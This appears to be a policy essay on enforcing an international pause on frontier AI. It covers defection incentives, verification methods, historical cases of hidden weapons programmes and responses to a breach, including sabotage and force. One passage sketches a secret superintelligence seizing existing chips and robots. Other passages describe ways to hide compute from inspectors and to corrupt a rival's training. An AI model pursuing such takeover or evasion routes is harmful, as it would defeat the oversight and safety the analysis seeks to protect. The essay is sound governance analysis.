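The AI Futures Project concludes that a secret programme would not be worth attempting with a chance of success below 10%, but that depends on the value of the prize as well as the odds. Suppose that the benefits of membership and the penalty for cheating are both worth 10, as in the earlier example, but the chance of discovery is 70%. A programme with a 10% overall chance of success would then be worth attempting if the prize was worth more than 150. If the prize was worth 1,000, an overall chance of only 1.4% would be enough to justify the attempt.

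A much harsher penalty would change this. If the penalty for discovery were 200 instead of 10, the programme would need an overall chance of success of about 15% to be worthwhile, even with a prize of 1,000. Such a high penalty is plausible under Plan A, because the final sanction is to destroy the cheat's compute, and a war might follow. The project's conclusion is reasonable for a government that expects to lose that much, but not for one that doubts its rivals would carry out the threat.

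A reader of the AI Futures Project's newsletter objected that China could gain from a secret programme even if it failed, because signing the agreement would slow American progress while China ran the programme. The reader therefore thought China was much more likely to cheat than the project's figure for success suggested.

The objection combines two decisions, whether to sign and whether to cheat. Signing would slow the United States whether or not China also cheated, so the slowdown is a benefit of membership. It gives China a reason to join and more to lose if it is caught cheating, because the United States would presumably resume at full speed. But the slowdown does make a secret programme more likely to succeed, since a programme that needs ten years has little hope against a rival that could finish in two. A government could sign mainly to gain this time, with no intention of complying.

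One of Plan A's authors responded to a similar worry, that the United States would use up its lead during a pause, by saying that better monitoring would make both governments very confident by 2040 that no secret programme existed. Even without better monitoring, he thought a programme of that size would very probably be discovered. He defends the claim that the chance of success is low, but doesn't address how much a government might value even a small chance of success.

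A government might also want a secret programme as insurance, in case the agreement collapses or its rival is cheating too. Alexander notes that the START and New START nuclear treaties lasted for a few decades before Russia and the United States let them lapse, and that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. In the earlier example with a prize of 100 and a 5% chance of success, cheating was worth 7.2 and complying 10. If the government also sees a 20% chance that the agreement will collapse, and would value an undiscovered programme at 50 in that case, cheating would be worth about 13.8. A secret programme could therefore be attractive as insurance even if the chance of winning would not justify it.

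The value of the insurance depends on what each side would have left after a collapse. Under Plan A, both superpowers would still have their legal data centres, and the researcher Tom Davidson has criticised the plan for leaving so much "dry tinder". A hidden 500,000 chips would add very little to those data centres. But if each side carried out its threat to destroy the other's data centres, the hidden chips might be the only large supply either had left. The threat meant to deter cheating could therefore make a secret reserve more valuable.

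A complete halt would make hidden chips more valuable from the start. In the discussion of the scenario, one of Plan A's authors argued that a programme with 100,000 chips would give a state little advantage under Plan A, but might give it a large one if everyone else had dismantled their chip industries. After ten years of slow improvements in algorithms, such a programme might be close to automating AI research, and its rivals would have nothing to compete with.

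The critic who preferred to control hardware thought that Plan A was more dangerous. In a world without advanced chips or robots, a secret superintelligence would still have to build factories and an army, which other states would probably notice and attack. Under Plan A, millions of chips and a large robot industry would already exist, and the superintelligence might need to seize only a small part of them.

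## Being caught in time, and what happens then

A secret programme with few chips might need years to succeed, so other states would have time to look for it. But the prospect of discovery would deter a defector only if those states could still respond effectively. The response window is the time in which they can respond to a breach before it gives the defector a lasting advantage. In the defection formula, d is the chance of discovery within that window, and P depends on what the other states are willing to do after discovery.

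### How a breach could come to light

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors would check that developers describe their training runs truthfully, that the resulting models pass the required tests, that declared data centres do no unreported work, and that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. The last task matters most for catching a breakaway programme. The paper proposes six verification methods that would work largely independently of one another.

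| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness and main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | What each chip has been doing | Some versions are common, but strong ones face unsolved technical problems |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Whether the data matches the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Whether declared work accounts for all the activity | Could fit existing chips, but has unsolved technical problems |
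| Whistleblower programmes | Any kind of breach | Could start now, but depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Any kind of breach | Could start now, but people may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Any kind of breach | Already exists, but other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The chip features, taps and sensors are largely untested. Baker and colleagues expect states could get around them until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and colleagues think good security features for chips are two to five years away. Until then, their draft would require inspectors to be present at data centres or the owners to switch the chips off. The RAND paper has not had formal peer review, and it covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

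These devices are also most useful in data centres that inspectors already know about. To find a hidden one, inspectors could compare the chips they have counted with chip makers' sales records, look for unexplained electricity use, or follow up reports from spies. Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres. Scher and colleagues think this depends on the size of the data centre. They consider sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents hard to hide and expect intelligence services to find those with about 10,000, but they are unsure about those with about 1,000 and think sites with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

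A defector with 500,000 chips could therefore try to spread them over 500 sites of 1,000 chips each. Training one model across so many sites would be slow with current methods, and the MIRI draft would ban research into better ones. The defector would also need buildings, power and technicians in 500 places, so more people could reveal the programme.

Inspectors could watch researchers as well as chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that only hundreds of them are critical to frontier development. Their draft would let American and Chinese officials interview such people, monitor where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. If several well-known researchers left their jobs without explanation, that could be a useful warning. But a few people working on a new kind of AI with ordinary computers might escape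 notice.

If these methods raised suspicions, a country could ask for a challenge inspection. Under the MIRI draft, the suspected state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious but would not prove that a programme existed.

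Whistleblowers could reveal a site that no satellite would detect. The MIRI draft would offer them and their families asylum, cancel any secrecy agreement that stopped them from reporting a breach, and treat retaliation as a violation. If 200 people know about a secret programme and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them will. If each person's chance is only 0.1%, the figure falls to 18%. A dictatorship that can punish a scientist's relatives might reduce these chances much further.

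### Iraq before 1991

Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme for about a decade while it was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and admitted inspectors. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a reactor Iraq had bought from France. Iraq then put much more effort into enriching uranium in secret. One of its methods used large electromagnets. The United States had largely abandoned this technique after the Second World War because it was so inefficient, and foreign analysts weren't expecting anyone to use it.

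International inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, and confirmed that its declared material was still there. They had no mandate to search the rest of the site, where Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment in other buildings. Intelligence agencies did little better. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the American target list included two nuclear sites, but inspectors later found more than twenty.

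Inspectors found Iraq's secret enrichment sites only because Iraq had lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to accept far more intrusive inspections. An Iraqi engineer who fled that year also helped by describing the enrichment work. Iraq had not yet built a bomb, and experts disagree about how close it was. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency approved a stronger model agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared material. An AI agreement could include such powers from the start, but a breakaway programme might still use methods that nobody was watching for.

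### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union hid an even larger programme. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, to develop biological weapons. The convention had no inspectors. Biopreparat eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of whom knew only about their own part of the work.

Western governments had an early warning in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected a weapons accident, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. The scale of the programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, fled to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, added much more detail after moving to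 the United States in 1992.

Britain and the United States needed more than a decade to get convincing evidence of the programme. The Soviet Union was a nuclear power, and in 1990 the two governments raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, partly because they did not want to weaken him in public. Russia admitted to the programme in 1992.

An AI programme might be harder to hide than a weapons laboratory, but it might also need less time. If monitors took ten years on average to find a secret programme, as in Iraq, and were equally likely to find it in any month, they would have only about a 10% chance of finding it within a year.

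### Gan's agreement game

The amount of monitoring needed depends on the length of the response window. The economist Li Gan models an agreement between two countries to pause frontier AI while continuing safety research in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). One country is six months ahead. Each has to decide whether to join, how much monitoring to pay for, and whether to cheat.

Each country gets a payoff of C = 2.5 if both pause and R = 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances while the other keeps waiting, the first gets T = 3.2 and the second gets S = 0.6. These payoffs partly reflect assumed risks of catastrophe, which are 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma, unlike Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

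A country that discovers a breach in time restarts its own programme, which leaves the cheat with a payoff of 1.0 instead of 3.2. If p is the chance that nobody discovers the breach in time, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2p + 1.0(1 − p). This equals 2.5, the payoff from complying, when p is about 68%. Monitoring therefore deters cheating if it has at least about a 32% chance of finding a secret programme within the window.

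Gan assumes that discoveries happen at random, averaging m per month. The chance of no discovery in a window of w months is then e^(−mw). To keep this at or below 68%, m must be at least 0.383/w, where 0.383 is the natural logarithm of 2.2/1.5. A 12-month window requires 0.032 discoveries per month, or about one every 31 months. If the window is half as long, monitoring has to be twice as intensive.

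The countries also have to prefer monitored cooperation to racing. Cooperating instead of racing raises each country's payoff by 1.5, and monitoring lowers it by 27m, so they will refuse to join if m has to be higher than 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Dividing 0.383 by this maximum gives the critical window, 6.89 months. If the actual window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would lower each country's payoff by more than cooperation raises it.

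In the main example, the window is the time the weaker country would need to catch up with the paused leader. It starts at 12 months, twice the original lead, because the weaker country has less to copy as it gets closer. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later progresses faster. The catch-up time falls to 8.61 months after a year and 6.89 months at month 18.9, when cooperation breaks down. By month 24 it is 5.74 months, even though the gap between the two countries' AI systems has not changed.

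Gan stresses that the inputs are illustrative, and the date when cooperation ends is very sensitive to them. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling it would prevent any agreement. Cooperation would last only until month 10.9 if the leader needed two months to restart its programme, or if compute doubled every three months instead of every six. The MIRI draft could slow the growth of compute, because its Executive Council could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year.

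Rivals with more equal compute would have less time to catch a breakaway. If the weaker country had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months by breaking away at the start of the pause. At the original monitoring cost, the two countries could not begin to cooperate. This matters for the United States and China if China closes the gap in chips.

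The model may also be too pessimistic, because it treats the leader as beaten once the cheat passes it during the pause. In the main example, a leader that waited the full 36 months before restarting would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A short window is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is enough, for example because the cheat could use it to attack.

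### Deterring a breakout and stopping one

A monitoring system that deters a cautious government might do little to stop a reckless one. At the deterrence threshold, 68% of breakouts would still succeed. Even if both countries spent their entire gain from cooperation on monitoring at the start of the pause, 51% would succeed. To reduce the share to 10%, each country would have to spend about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

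Deterrence also depends on T, the value a government places on a successful breakout. The example sets T at 3.2. With the other inputs unchanged, the countries cannot start cooperating if T is above about 3.9, and a ruler who expected a strategic monopoly could easily value a breakout more highly than that.

### Adding the benefits of membership

Gan's game does not include benefits like those a joint lab might offer. The table below includes them, so its results are new calculations, not Gan's findings. Suppose each country receives a benefit worth 0.5 while it is in good standing. C then rises from 2.5 to 3.0, and the gain from cooperating rises from 1.5 to 2.0.

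If a cheat loses the benefit as soon as it starts cheating, T remains 3.2. The critical window is then ln(2.2/2.0) × 27/2.0, or about 1.3 months. If the cheat keeps the benefit until it is caught, T rises to 3.7, and the critical window is ln(2.7/2.0) × 27/2.0, or about 4.1 months. The last row instead adds a penalty of 0.5 for a country caught cheating.

| Change to the example | Critical window | Breakouts that succeed at the deterrence threshold | Cooperation lasts until | If the weaker country has equal compute |
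|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 months | 68% | Month 18.9 | Never begins |
| Benefit lost at once | 1.3 months | 91% | Month 31.8 | Month 23 |
| Benefit kept until caught | 4.1 months | 74% | Month 31.8 | Month 2 |
| Penalty if caught | 5.4 months | 74% | About month 26 | Never begins |

The game ends at month 31.8, because after that a secret programme could not catch up before the planned 36-month pause ended. In the main example, either kind of benefit is enough to reach that point. Between countries with equal compute, the benefit makes a lasting difference only if a country that cheats loses it immediately.

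A country that cheated in secret would normally keep its benefits until somebody noticed, so 4.1 months is the more realistic figure. The members could make a benefit depend on regular proof that a country had no hidden chips, but reliable proof would also expose the cheating.

Benefits of this size do more than an equal penalty because they also make the countries willing to pay for more monitoring. They raise the highest value of T at which cooperation can begin from about 3.9 to 5.4, even if a cheat keeps them until it is caught. However, members might be tempted to save money by monitoring less. As the third column of the table shows, fewer governments would want to cheat, but those that did would be more likely to succeed.

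The benefit could come from new medicines or shared safety research, which might leave both countries better off. If the leader instead gave the weaker country 0.5 out of its own gain from cooperating, the leader's gain would fall to 1.0. The leader would then need a critical window of about 14 months, longer than the 12 months in the example, so the agreement would never begin.

### Expulsion

Expelling a cheat is the mildest response, and the other members could often do it quickly. It would work best against a small state that relied on them for chips and models. The MIRI draft would deny AI chips and chip-making equipment to states outside the agreement, and Scher and colleagues suggest that members could also stop those states from renting chips remotely. The threat of expulsion is believable because most members would lose little by carrying it out. But chips the expelled state already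 had would keep working, perhaps for longer than the response window.

A major power would have less to fear. The United States and China could both continue with their own companies and data centres, and other members might not want to lose them as customers. Under the MIRI draft, they would also be the first two members of an Executive Council that acts by consensus, so neither could be formally penalised without its own agreement. Expulsion might also end inspections just when the other members most needed them.

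A private group has no membership to lose. The members could threaten its host government instead, but this would be unfair and probably ineffective if the government had been searching honestly or did not control its territory.

### Resuming the race

A major power could respond to a breach by restarting its own AI development, without needing anyone's permission or having to attack a nuclear-armed rival. In Gan's example, the threat to restart is believable because restarting is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. Restarting would be easier under Plan A, where companies would still have their staff and data centres, than after decades under the MIRI draft.

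The threat to abandon an agreement may be harder to believe when racing is very dangerous, even though that danger strengthens the case for an agreement. Gan also tried the risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which racing from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather let the other country cheat than join a race that would probably kill everyone. Its threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months, when safety research has made a race less dangerous, and cooperation lasts from then until month 10.4.

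Badly designed benefits could also weaken the threat. Suppose the country that kept the rules keeps receiving its benefit of 0.5 while it waits, but loses it if it restarts. Waiting would be worth 1.1 and restarting 1.0, so the country would wait. The rules should therefore let a country keep its benefits if it restarts in response to another's breach.

A renewed race would usually be an excessive response to cheating by a small state or a private group. The United States and China would expose themselves to each other's programmes to stop a much weaker one. A joint lab, if one existed, could speed up its own work instead, but it would still be taking more risks because of one small cheat.

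### Sabotage and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers can already deter one another through sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed. A state that tried to gain a strategic monopoly would expect its rivals to disable its project before it finished.

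The rivals would begin with espionage. They might then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. If that failed, they could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply with cyberweapons, then bomb the data centre or threaten other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on what these steps mean, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also recommend building data centres far from cities.

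Sabotage has several advantages against a major power. A large AI project depends on thousands of chips and many employees, so rivals could disrupt it in many ways. Training runs often go wrong anyway, which makes sabotage easier to deny. States would not need a treaty to use it, and could threaten it to demand inspections. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) could therefore support an agreement as well as replace one.

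Barnett and Scher (2025) doubt in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that such a standoff would be stable. It works only if states can see one another's projects clearly and reliably disrupt them, and both conditions could change as the technology does. Security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough to let rival governments in. They rate the risk of war as high, but they call thinking about the arrangement "nascent" and want more research.

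Secret programmes are hard to sabotage, especially at well-hidden sites, because a rival cannot corrupt a training run it does not know about. Deniable sabotage is also a poor deterrent, because a government that blames bad luck for its failures has no reason to stop. Once it realises it was sabotaged, it might retaliate against its rival's legal data centres.

A small state would find it harder to retaliate, so threats of sabotage against it are easier to believe. Stuxnet, a computer program reportedly created by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. Iran's nuclear programme survived, and both countries bombed its facilities in June 2025. Sabotage may therefore only delay a determined state. A delay of a year could still be valuable if it gave other countries time to negotiate or restart their own work.

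Sabotage could damage a group's computers, but the threat of it might not deter people who did not expect to survive or did not care. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that terrorists and similar groups are too unpredictable for MAIM. They would rely on keeping chips, model weights and dangerous AI capabilities from such groups.

### Force

The MIRI draft openly allows force as a last resort. If there were credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, a member could seize chips or bomb a data centre. It would have to explain its target publicly, stop once the threat was gone, and submit to review by the Executive Council. Other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues include these rules because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows what to expect.

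Destroying a major power's known data centres would be technically possible. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long as usual and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A government that believed its survival was at stake might attack despite the risk.

But a nuclear power could strike back, and a promise not to retaliate would mean little once missiles were falling on its territory. The United States seriously considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided not to, even though China had no bomb until it tested one in 1964. An attacker would also need to be very sure of its evidence, and a major power can keep such evidence in dispute for a long time, as Sverdlovsk showed.

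Small states have much more reason to fear an attack. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors, and Iran's facilities came under attack in 2025. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb without being attacked, partly because its artillery could devastate Seoul. A small state that has a powerful ally, or that can threaten a nearby city in this way, might expect the same restraint. Force can also lead a state to hide its programme more carefully, as seems to have happened in Iraq after 1981.

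A private group would usually face the police rather than an army. Its own government could raid its buildings, seize its chips and arrest its leaders with little risk of war, so this is the most credible threat of force. If that government was unwilling or too weak to act, foreign governments might have to. In either case, a raid could come too late if the group had already trained or stolen a powerful model, because someone might have copied the weights to another country.
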